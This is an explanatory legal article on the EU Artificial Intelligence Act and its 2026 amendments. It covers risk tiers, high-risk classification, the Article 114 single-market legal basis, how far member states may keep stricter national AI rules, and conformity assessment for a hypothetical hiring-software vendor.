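# Transparency and the Single Market in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act

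## What the AI Act is and whom it binds

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of member state governments, adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The EU chose binding rules to address the risks of AI. Regulators in other parts of the world have mostly used ethics guidelines and recommendations, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

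The AI Act is a regulation, one of the EU's two main forms of legislation. The other, the directive, sets a result and leaves each member state to write its own law to reach it. A regulation needs no such national law, and the last line of *Article 113* makes the AI Act "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A software company in Tallinn and a bank in Lisbon therefore work from the same text. Member states still have duties under the Act, chiefly naming the authorities that enforce it and setting penalties. The Act's stated aims are a better-functioning single market and wider use of AI that people can trust, with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

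### What counts as an AI system

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input what outputs to produce, whether decisions, recommendations, predictions or content. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, follows the Commission's non-binding guidelines and divides the definition into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs and interaction.

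Most of the seven elements of the definition exclude almost nothing, since all software is machine-based, nearly all of it has outputs, and adaptiveness is optional. The element that separates AI systems from other software is inference. A program that only carries out rules which people have written down in full infers nothing, and recital 12 (one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles) excludes it. Suppose one lender refuses everyone with an income below a fixed sum, and another relies on a model trained on past loans to predict who will default. Both may refuse the same applicant, but only the second lender has used an AI system. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* makes whether something is an AI system the first item on its checklist, since some automated decision-making falls outside the Act altogether.

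The Act can also cover systems that do not use machine learning. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, added a list of technologies for the bodies that assess AI systems, and one of its codes covers expert systems and other symbolic AI, which people build from encoded knowledge. A traditional credit scorecard is a fixed sum of points, but a statistician once fitted the weights to past data, so one can argue either way about whether it counts as an AI system.

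### Providers, deployers and affected persons

The Act places the heaviest duties on providers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Putting into service includes first use by the developer itself, so a bank that builds a credit model for its own loan desk is a provider even if it never sells the model. The bank is also a deployer, meaning a company, public body or person that uses an AI system under its own authority. People who use AI in their private lives are not deployers. Importers, distributors, authorised representatives and product manufacturers have smaller roles. The Act calls all of these parties, including providers and deployers, "operators".

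Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), which maps the Act's six categories of actor, treats this as role transformation. For example, an employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applications has, on a plain reading, turned it into a recruitment system and takes on all of a provider's obligations.

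The chatbot's maker then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The AI Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A maker does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough for that, and the employer in the example would then have a provider's duties without the maker's documentation or other help.

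Article 2 of the adopted text, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), covers providers anywhere in the world that place systems on the EU market. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use their system's output in the EU. The Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, or systems built solely for scientific research.

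Affected persons are people subject to decisions made with the help of an AI system, such as job applicants, borrowers and claimants. Article 2 includes them in the Act's scope, but "affected person" is not among the 68 terms defined in Article 3. This omission is consistent with the Act's structure, since most of its duties are owed by providers to deployers or by both to the authorities. Affected persons have few rights of their own: a right to complain to an authority, some rights to notice, and a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

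### The tiers

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, added by the AI Omnibus, took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Providers breach it if they market a system for that purpose, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers breach it only if they use a system for that purpose.

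High-risk systems are the next level below banned practices and are legal if they meet certain conditions. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, give deployers usable information, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It must show that it has met these requirements before the system goes on sale. The third level covers systems subject to disclosure duties under Article 50, such as chatbots and image generators. All other systems, which make up most AI, are in the lowest level.

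In *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliament's research service labels that bottom tier "not regulated", which is very nearly right. Article 4 still requires all providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy. Since the AI Omnibus, they only have to take measures towards this and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

The Act sorts uses rather than technologies, and its tiers overlap. The pyramid that both institutions use to illustrate the tiers wrongly suggests that each technology belongs in only one. For example, an employer may not use emotion recognition on staff, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop that uses it on customers has a high-risk system and must also tell them about it under Article 50, because disclosure duties apply in addition to the high-risk rules.

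The Act treats general-purpose AI models separately from the risk pyramid. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. According to the European Parliament, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, with further duties for the most capable ones. A finished product can come under both sets of rules. If a company builds a CV-sorting service on another developer's language model, the developer is responsible for the model and the company for the service.

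### Two routes into the high-risk class

The first route to high-risk status is through product safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission's usual example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

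The legislators rewrote the definition of a safety component in 2026 because it was unclear. A component qualifies if it has a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. Under the AI Omnibus, it has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A new paragraph excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, user assistance and the like. The next paragraph restores any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The provider's own description therefore largely determines whether a component has a safety function, but it cannot determine whether the component's failure would be dangerous. Software that reorders supplies for a surgical robot is excluded, while software that merely smooths the movement of the robot's arm could well qualify if a fault in it would injure the patient.

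The AI Omnibus also exempted machinery from most of the AI Act by moving it from Section A to Section B of Annex I. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law. Hardly any of the Act applies to products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, and the sector's own law has to include the requirements instead. The Omnibus therefore obliged the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

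The second route is a list of uses in *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. The employment area includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, such as those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, and systems for deciding on promotion or dismissal. The essential services area includes systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score. One reason the European Commission gives for singling out such uses is that when nobody can find out why a system reached its result, it is hard to tell whether it put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

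The entries are narrowly defined. The one on credit scoring covers only systems that assess natural persons, so it leaves out those that rate companies. It also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The list includes pricing of life and health insurance but not of car insurance. Most entries also depend on what the system is "intended" for, which, under Article 3, is judged by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A vendor that advertises a tool for ranking candidates will therefore struggle to rule out that use in the manual.

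A system on the list can still escape through Article 6(3), if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning CVs into a common format;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished document;
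- it detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating the file.

The last sentence of the paragraph greatly narrows this exemption by making a listed system that profiles people high-risk in every case. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. That definition covers any automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, including work performance, economic situation and reliability. Evaluating a borrower's creditworthiness from the borrower's data is profiling almost by definition, and so is ranking applicants by their CVs. The exemption is therefore unavailable for the core cases of hiring and lending, whatever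 the human reviewer does afterwards, and only tools at the margin of those decisions can use it. The profiling rule seems to conflict even with one of the Act's own examples of a marginal tool. Recital 53 illustrates the third condition with software that checks whether a teacher has departed from his or her usual grading pattern, and it is hard to see how such a check avoids evaluating the teacher's work.

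The exemption is also narrow in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In an example about matching jobseekers with vacancies, the Commission refuses the exemption because the system's recommendations directly affect which candidates reach an employer. Article 6(5) required the Commission to issue guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. It missed that deadline and published the draft later. According to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, it took comments on the draft until 23 July.

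The provider assesses for itself whether the exemption applies, without advance approval from any authority. It documents the assessment before the system goes on the market and enters the system in an EU database. A national authority can ask for the documentation later. The AI Omnibus kept the registration but cut two items from the entry, including the short summary of the provider's grounds, so the public can still learn which condition a provider relies on but no longer why the provider thinks the system meets it.

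### From the 2021 proposal to the AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, classing every system in Annex III as high-risk. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, according to the chronology at europeansources.info. The Council wanted to exempt systems from the high-risk category if their output was purely accessory to a decision, and the Parliament wanted a test of significant risk. Article 6(3) draws on both. The two institutions also added the chapter on general-purpose models. They reached a deal on 9 December 2023, which the Parliament approved on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. Their presidents signed the Act on 13 June, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, though most of its duties did not yet apply.

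The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them because the technical standards that providers needed were late, as were many of the national authorities. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The AI Omnibus was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the postponed rules would have applied.

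### When the rules apply

The table follows Articles 111 and 113 as the European Union amended them. The last column gives the dates in the 2024 text. *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), from the German occupational safety commission KAN, sets out the main stages of that timetable.

| Date | What applies | Date in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, first eight prohibitions | Same |
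| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI models; governance; most rules on penalties | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including the disclosure duties of Article 50 | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | None (new ban) |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic content under Article 50(2), for generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
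| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Same |
| 31 December 2030 | Components of the EU's own large IT systems (such as border databases) in place before 2 August 2027 | Same |

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system already on the market only if the system's design changes significantly after the high-risk rules begin to apply. For hiring and credit-scoring systems, that date is 2 December 2027. The prohibitions apply regardless of when a system entered the market. Apart from the prohibitions, the wording exempts operators from "this Regulation", which on its face means the whole Act, not just the high-risk requirements.

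Under the recitals, the test applies to the type and model. If one unit was lawfully on the market before the cut-off, the provider may go on selling units of the same type and model, with no new obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor that releases a CV filter in November 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged to a new employer in 2033, and the high-risk rules would not apply to the system that employer's applicants face. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, but there is no such deadline for systems sold to private employers and banks.

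How much this exemption matters depends on what counts as a significant change, which Article 3 does not define. It does define the related term "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An old system never had such an assessment, so the definition is hard to apply to one. The wording about units and models also suits physical products such as lifts better than software that a vendor hosts and updates every few weeks. If retraining a credit model on fresh data counts as changing its design, most commercial systems will lose the exemption within months. If it does not, a vendor can keep a system current and outside the high-risk rules for years, which gives vendors a reason to launch before the cut-off.

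## The single-market aim and its legal basis

The high-risk rules begin on the same dates in all 27 member states. This is an effect of harmonisation, which replaces differing national rules with a common EU rule so that goods and services can move between countries. The extent of harmonisation under the AI Act is disputed, and it determines whether a country may still adopt stricter AI rules.

Suppose an EU law obliges banks to tell refused borrowers the main reason for the refusal. Under minimum harmonisation, member states must meet this standard but can require more, so Portugal could also make banks show borrowers the data behind the decision. Under full harmonisation, also called maximum harmonisation, Portugal could not add this requirement. A bank with customers in several countries would benefit from full harmonisation because it could use the same refusal letter in all of them,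 but borrowers would get less information in countries that would otherwise have required more.

Even full harmonisation displaces national rules only within the field that the EU law covers. An EU law on loan refusal letters, for example, would leave Portugal free to cap interest rates. Most of the argument about which national rules the AI Act displaces is about how wide its field is.

### The stated aims in 2021 and 2024

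The memorandum that opens the European Commission's *Laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) lists four objectives:

- AI systems on the EU market should be safe and respect existing law on fundamental rights and EU values;
- legal certainty should make it easier to invest and innovate;
- authorities should enforce existing law on rights and safety more effectively;
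- a single market for lawful, safe and trustworthy AI should develop without fragmenting.

The words "existing law" appear in two of the four aims. The Commission was mainly offering a way to enforce rights people already had, which helps explain why affected persons got so few new ones. A few pages later, where it had to justify the EU's power to act, the Commission called the proper functioning of the internal market the proposal's primary objective.

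In the draft that the Council of the EU circulated for member states' comments in 2021, Article 1 has no statement of purpose and begins with what the regulation lays down. The legislators later added a purpose clause at the start of the article. In the adopted text from the Council, this clause names the single market and trustworthy AI as the Act's two aims, to be pursued while supporting innovation and strongly protecting people's health, safety and rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Courts read the other articles of a law in the light of its purpose, so someone who argues for a generous reading of an individual right can now cite an article and not just a recital.

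The market argument hardly changed between the Commission's draft and the final regulation. Recital 3 states that diverging national rules may fragment the internal market and reduce legal certainty. Under recital 1, the regulation ensures free movement and so prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". The legislators kept that sentence from the Commission's draft.

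### The argument for an EU law

The EU has only the powers that its treaties give it, and no treaty article gives it a power to regulate AI. The Act therefore rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. The argument runs as follows:

1. Member states have differing rules on AI or are likely to adopt them.
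2. The differences obstruct trade between member states or distort competition.
3. Article 114 allows common rules that remove or prevent such obstacles.
4. The AI Act consists of such rules.

Two rulings show how much a court will accept under Article 114, which had other numbers in earlier treaties. The stricter one is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), usually known as Tobacco Advertising. At Germany's request, the Court annulled a 1998 directive that had banned almost all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products. It held that Article 114 gives no general power to regulate the internal market, and that a measure must genuinely aim to improve how that market works. The Court reasoned that if differences between national laws and an abstract risk to trade were enough to justify a measure, judges would have nothing left to review.

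In Vodafone, the more permissive ruling, four mobile operators challenged an EU cap on the price of calls made abroad and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarises the ruling in its press release *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010).

### Are national rules likely to diverge?

The EU can legislate before national laws clash. In Tobacco Advertising, the Court accepted that no country was then blocking foreign newspapers that carried tobacco advertisements, but it found future obstacles probable because national laws were becoming steadily stricter. In Vodafone, the EU acted before national price caps had diverged. Public authorities and consumer groups across the EU had long complained about roaming prices, existing law had failed to bring them down, and member states were under pressure to act. These conditions made divergent national measures likely, which the Court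 considered sufficient.

The Commission's own evidence on AI was thinner. It wrote in 2021 that some member states were considering national rules, but neither that passage nor recital 3 of the adopted Act names a country or a law. There were other signs of pressure for legislation. The Commission received 1,215 contributions to its consultation, and a large majority of respondents saw gaps in the law or a need for new legislation. France had regulated algorithmic decisions by public bodies since 2016. Italy passed a national AI law in 2025, but a court would judge the Act on what legislators could foresee when they adopted it.

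After the Vodafone judgment, the prospect of differing national AI laws is very probably enough to justify basing the Act on Article 114. Vodafone concerned roaming prices, which were high because of weak competition, not because national laws differed. The EU capped them partly so that member states would not do so first. On that reasoning, Article 114 can support a law on almost any problem that many Europeans want solved, because public pressure makes national laws likely. Some will see this as a flaw in the judgment.

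### Do the differences obstruct trade?

Tobacco Advertising is more demanding on this point. The Court examined each kind of advertising separately. Magazines and newspapers cross borders, so a common rule on advertisements in them could help trade. Posters, parasols, ashtrays and cinema spots mostly stay in one place, and banning tobacco advertisements on them did not help trade in parasols or ashtrays.

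In its 2000 Tobacco Advertising judgment, the Court of Justice accepted that the EU could use its single-market powers to ban tobacco advertising in magazines, which are traded across borders, but not on ashtrays used in hotels and cafés. Most commercial AI resembles the magazines. Without common rules, a company that sells CV-ranking software in ten EU countries would have to build and document it to ten sets of rules. But the Act also covers systems that an organisation builds for its own use, such as a city council's tool for sorting benefit claims. Nobody sells the tool and no foreign council wants it, so the single-market basis for regulating it seems much weaker.

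The Court of Justice of the European Union's reasoning in Tobacco Advertising gives the EU two arguments for covering in-house systems under Article 114. The first is that the article also covers appreciable distortions of competition. The Court counted differences in production costs, but not the advantage that advertising agencies enjoy in lenient countries, which it found remote and indirect. A bank that builds its own credit model competes with lenders elsewhere, and the cost of complying with AI rules is a cost of production. The second argument is that a law may include provisions that do nothing for trade if they stop people from getting around those that do. If the Act exempted in-house systems, companies could avoid it by developing in-house. Both arguments work for the bank, but neither works well for a local council, court or asylum office that writes its own software, since these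 bodies have no competitors and little reason to avoid a product rule.

Even so, a successful challenge to one such use would be unlikely to invalidate the whole Act. In Tobacco Advertising the Court annulled the entire directive because only the legislators could have rewritten its single general ban. Annex III is a list, so a court could remove one entry and leave the rest. The EU later adopted a narrower tobacco directive covering advertising in media other than television, and the Court dismissed Germany's challenge to it in December 2006 (Weißenborn, 2007, *Court of Justice of the European Communities*). The two-month period for challenging the AI Act directly has passed, but a company could still dispute its validity before a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. The mobile operators took that route in Vodafone, starting in the High Court of England and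 Wales.

### Does the Act remove the obstacles?

The 1998 tobacco directive was also defective because it let member states impose stricter rules without obliging them to admit products that complied with it. A manufacturer could comply fully and still be kept out of a national market. Other directives of the time, on cigarette labels and tar content, also allowed stricter national measures but guaranteed that compliant goods could circulate.

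Unlike many EU product laws, the AI Act has no separate article guaranteeing free movement, and the promise of free movement in recital 1 is not binding on its own. But the Act gives member states no general permission to be stricter. For high-risk systems, it sets detailed requirements that apply directly in every member state, with a CE marking to show that a system meets them. A court seems unlikely to find that this does too little for trade.

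The lowest tier, which covers most AI systems, is more awkward because the Act imposes almost no requirements on it. If the Act also stops member states from regulating these systems, it opens the market by leaving a large amount of software with almost no AI-specific rules. If member states remain free to regulate them, their rules can diverge and again obstruct the single market.

The EU also has to show that member states could not do the job well enough themselves (subsidiarity) and that the law goes no further than necessary (proportionality). The Act is likely to pass both tests. On subsidiarity, the European Commission argued that AI can be embedded in any product or service that circulates in the single market, and that differing national rules would protect people unevenly. On proportionality, it pointed to the risk tiers, which put heavy duties on only a few systems. The Court gives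 the legislators wide discretion in complex economic matters and intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. In Vodafone, the Court gave weight to the fact that the roaming caps were temporary and exceptional. The AI Act is neither, which may make a small difference.

### A market power used to protect rights

Many of the Act's best-known provisions have little to do with trade. The legislators banned social scoring because it is unjust, not out of concern about differing rules for exporters of social-scoring software. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights does not create one (Article 51(2)). So a critic can argue that the EU has used its power over the market to do something the treaties never entrusted to it.

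Germany made the same complaint in Tobacco Advertising. It argued that the directive's "centre of gravity" was public health, a subject on which the treaty expressly ruled out harmonisation. The Court held that the legislators may rely on Article 114 as long as its conditions are met, even if health is "a decisive factor in the choices to be made". This makes sense, because national laws on AI exist mostly to protect people, and a common law that replaces them has to choose some level of protection. If the EU could harmonise only for commercial reasons, it would have to choose a low level.

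The reply is somewhat weaker when applied to AI. The Court relied on treaty text requiring harmonisation to aim at a high level of health protection. The matching passage today, Article 114(3), lists health, safety, environmental protection and consumer protection, but not fundamental rights. Defenders of the Act can answer that the Charter binds the EU's legislators whatever power they use, so they could hardly write rules for hiring software and ignore discrimination.

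Outright bans are the hardest to defend as single-market measures, since banning a product does not help anyone to trade in it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images, and cites Article 114 as its only legal basis. Part of the ban covers general image generators without reasonable safeguards. The market argument is credible there, because the maker of a lawful product learns what it must do to sell it in every member state. But there is no lawful trade to protect in software built only to undress people in photographs. To defend that part of the ban, the EU would have to argue that the two kinds of software are hard to separate, or that a narrower ban would be easy to evade.

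### Why the Act also cites Article 16

Article 16 TFEU allows the EU to make rules on the processing of personal data, including by member states' authorities. In 2021 the Commission added it to Article 114 as a legal basis for the Act, only to support the limits on police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a watch list. Article 114 is a weak basis for those limits because police who scan a crowd are not engaged in trade.

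By 2024 the legislators had extended this second legal basis, Article 16. Recital 3 of the adopted Act cites it for limits on three police uses of AI: remote biometric identification, assessing the risk that individuals pose, and sorting people into categories by biometric data. The recital confines Article 16 to these rules, so the right to an explanation and the duties on employers and banks rest only on the power to regulate the single market.

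Because of the choice of legal basis, the Act's rules on police use of AI are not quite the same across the EU. Denmark and Ireland have treaty opt-outs in justice and home affairs, so Denmark is not bound by the police rules based on Article 16, and Ireland is bound only in part.

### Could the Act displace national rules it does not replace?

Soon after the Commission published its draft, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that member states could lose the power to regulate a vast range of software for which the EU had set no rules. The draft announced harmonised rules for the sale and use of "AI systems", a term it defined broadly enough to cover some features of most software. Its duties fell almost entirely on the high-risk minority. EU product laws do not usually harmonise areas in which they impose no requirements, but the draft seemed to do so.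 The two scholars described a "cliff edge" between high-risk systems and everything else.

They had little doubt that a country would need the Commission's permission to regulate the sale of AI systems in order to limit their carbon footprint or make them accessible to people with disabilities. They found the law unclear on whether a country could regulate the use of these systems, because comparable EU product laws had never put duties on users after installation or first use, so there was little to compare the draft with.

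A court cannot simply read the Act as setting only minimum standards. In a 2016 case brought by Philip Morris, the Court of Justice noted that a directive under Article 114 would be unlawful if it left member states free to add rules in a field it had harmonised. The Court upheld the tobacco law by finding that it harmonised only certain aspects of packaging. It could do so because the text referred to "certain aspects" and expressly let countries go further on some of them. The draft AI Act had no such language for its whole scope, only a clause preserving other duties on users of high-risk systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore doubted whether France could keep its transparency rules for public-sector algorithms.

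The legislators addressed some of these concerns. They narrowed the definition of an AI system, which excluded purely rule-based software. They added Article 2(11), which lets member states keep or adopt laws more favourable to workers where employers use AI. They also specified in Article 50(6) that the Act's disclosure duties for chatbots and synthetic content do not affect other transparency duties that national law places on deployers.

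Recital 9 is the most general statement of which national limits on AI the Act leaves in place. It preserves national laws that limit the use of AI systems if those laws fall outside the Act's scope or pursue legitimate aims "other than those pursued by this Regulation". It gives labour law and the protection of minors as examples, but only "insofar as they are not specific to AI systems". The new purpose clause narrows this exception, because Article 1 now lists health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment among the things the Act protects. A government will struggle to name a legitimate aim for restricting AI that is not already on that list.

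The sentence in recital 1 that worried the critics also remains in the Act. Article 5(5) expressly allows stricter national laws on remote biometric identification, and Article 2(11) does the same for laws protecting workers. These permissions can be read as implying that member states may not be stricter elsewhere, since neither clause would otherwise be necessary. The opposite reading draws on Article 1(2), which refers to "specific requirements for high-risk AI systems" and to transparency rules for "certain AI systems". This wording suggests partial harmonisation, the reading that allowed the tobacco law to be upheld in 2016.

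The safest conclusion is that the Act stops member states from setting their own requirements for the design and sale of AI systems, but leaves in place general laws that happen to affect AI, such as a ban on unfair dismissal. The text supports arguments both for and against allowing national restrictions written specifically for the use of AI.

### Permission to be stricter

A country whose law conflicts with the Act can ask the Commission for an exemption. Article 114(4) TFEU covers laws that the country already had when the EU measure was adopted. The country must show a major need, such as public policy, public security or health, or the protection of the environment or the working environment. Article 114(5) covers new laws and is much narrower, requiring new scientific evidence, a problem specific to that country that arose after the EU law, and a link to the environment or the working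 environment. The Commission normally has six months to decide, and if it does not decide in time, the law stands.

Neither paragraph mentions fundamental rights or consumers. France could try to defend its 2016 rules on public policy grounds. The Court of Justice accepted human dignity as a public policy ground in 2004, when it upheld a German ban on a game in which players pretended to kill each other with laser guns. A country that wanted a new law on opaque algorithms would have almost no chance of justifying it, because opaque algorithms are not an environmental problem and are not specific to any one country.

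The treaty's free-movement rules are another obstacle for national laws outside the harmonised field, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also stressed, because they apply even where the EU has not legislated. The Court has treated limits on using a product as barriers to trade if they leave people with little reason to buy it. A government can justify such limits on public-interest grounds, but it has to show that they are proportionate, and companies can keep challenging that in court.

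### Italy's Law 132/2025

Italy's national AI law has been in force since 10 October 2025. One clause provides that the law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act, but several of its provisions look like new obligations.

The easiest measure to defend is a criminal offence, punishable by one to five years in prison, for spreading deceptive AI-made or AI-altered images, video or audio that harm the person depicted. It punishes what someone does to a victim and does not restrict the sale of the software.

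Italian law requires lawyers, accountants and other professionals to tell their clients which AI systems they use. This is a transparency duty on deployers, so it fits Article 50(6) of the AI Act well. The same article of the Italian law also limits AI to supporting tasks and requires the professional's own intellectual work to prevail. This limit is more open to legal challenge because it restricts use, is specific to AI and, if courts applied it strictly, would give Italian law firms less reason to buy the more capable products. Italy's best argument is that the rule protects trust between client and professional and so belongs to the regulation of the professions, which is largely national.

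The law also requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI. Recital 9 includes protecting minors among its examples, but it excludes rules that are specific to AI, as this one is. Italy has a stronger case for the part of the rule that concerns children's data, because the GDPR lets each country set an age of consent for online services between 13 and 16, and Italy had already chosen 14.

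The no-new-obligations clause could preserve the Italian duties or undermine them, depending on how a court reads it. An Italian court might hold that the duties fall on people rather than AI systems and so do not conflict with the AI Act. It might instead hold that a professional who complies with the AI Act has no further obligations.

### A duty to explain systems that are not high-risk

If Spain required an explanation whenever AI helped set the price of car insurance, it would give drivers a right that the Act does not, because pricing car insurance is not on the Act's high-risk list.

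Whether the Spanish law survives depends heavily on whom it binds. If it forbids vendors to sell pricing models that cannot produce explanations, it sets a design requirement for an AI system, and the Act very likely displaces it. The exemptions in Article 114(4) and (5) would not help. If it obliges insurers to explain their prices to customers, it is a transparency duty on deployers. Article 50(6) then supports Spain, but it only stops the Act's own disclosure duties from displacing the national duty and does not expressly stop the rest of the Act from doing so. A judge who read recital 1 literally could still object that an explanation duty protects fundamental rights, which the Act already aims to do.

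Spain could avoid most of the difficulty with a law that doesn't single out AI. If every insurer had to explain every premium, whether a neural network or a clerk with a table had set it, the requirement would be ordinary insurance law. Drivers would get the same explanation, and companies could hardly call the law a restriction on AI. France's public-sector rules are partly similar, since they apply to algorithmic processing in general and bind the authority that takes the decision, so they have probably survived the AI Act.

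### A national rule on AI at work

Article 2(11) gives member states their clearest freedom and also permits collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. The 2026 amendments did not change it, as the comparison of old and new text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows. The labour lawyer Cristofolini concludes that the Act provides only a minimum shared framework for employment, and expects employers and trade unions to work out the rules for particular workplaces.

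Suppose Germany required employers to get the works council's agreement before using AI to rank staff for promotion. The Act obliges employers to inform workers about high-risk systems but not to consult them. The trade union federation industriAll Europe criticised this gap, though it welcomed the freedom the Act leaves to national law. The German rule would fill the gap, and Article 2(11) plainly allows it.

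Article 2(11) has limits, however. It refers to workers, and a rejected job applicant is not obviously one, although many people first encounter a high-risk system when they apply for a job. It also refers to employers' use of AI, so a requirement that vendors build their products differently for the German market would fall outside it. And because it only prevents the Act itself from blocking rules more favourable to workers, a vendor could still invoke the treaty's free-movement provisions against such rules. In Viking and Laval, both decided in 2007, the Court of Justice applied those provisions against trade unions' collective action.

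Under Article 2(11), employers that operate across the EU may face 27 sets of rules on AI at work, which is the result Article 114 is supposed to prevent. The 1998 tobacco directive was annulled partly because it left countries free to be stricter. The likely defence is that Article 2(11) affects how employers use a system, not whether vendors may sell it. An EU directive on AI at work could narrow the differences between countries, but the Finnish industry association Teknologiateollisuus opposes one in *AI at work*. It argues that each country would implement a directive in its own way, so companies would get duplicate rules at best and conflicting ones at worst.

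## How one set of requirements is applied across the EU

Member states may regulate how employers use AI, but companies that sell hiring software to employers must meet a single set of product requirements. Suppose a company in Ghent develops a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and plans to start selling it across the EU in 2028. Because the program ranks applicants, it is high-risk and the exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply.

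### From design to sale

Articles 8 to 15 contain what EU product law calls essential requirements, which fix the results a product must achieve and leave the technical method to its maker. Article 8 ties them to the program's intended purpose and to the state of the art. Under the other articles, the Ghent company must:

- run a risk management process throughout the program's life, covering risks such as a lower ranking for women who apply for technical jobs (Article 9);
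- train and test the program on relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias in them (Article 10);
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12);
- give employers usable instructions (Article 13);
- enable a recruiter to understand the program's limits and overrule it (Article 14);
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

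None of these articles contains a threshold, such as a minimum accuracy for a ranking or a maximum difference between men's and women's results.

The technical documentation describes how the program works, the reasons for its design, where the training data came from and the test results. It also lists the technical standards the company followed, or describes what it did instead. The company must keep this file for ten years and show it to authorities on request, but employers and applicants have no right under the Act to see it. Small companies may use a shorter form, and the AI Omnibus extended that option to mid-sized ones.

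The next step is the conformity assessment, which providers carry out themselves for almost every use in Annex III, with no outside review required. The Ghent company checks its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing, data and complaints) and compares the documentation with the essential requirements. It then confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the program after sale match the documentation.

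Biometric systems are the exception to self-assessment. The maker of a system that identifies people at a distance by their faces must have it assessed by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, unless the maker has fully applied the relevant standards. According to Recital 125, the legislators limited outside assessment to biometrics because certifiers had experience with product safety, and Annex III systems posed a different kind of risk. The recital presents self-assessment as a choice for an initial phase, and the Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and other Annex III uses without a new law.

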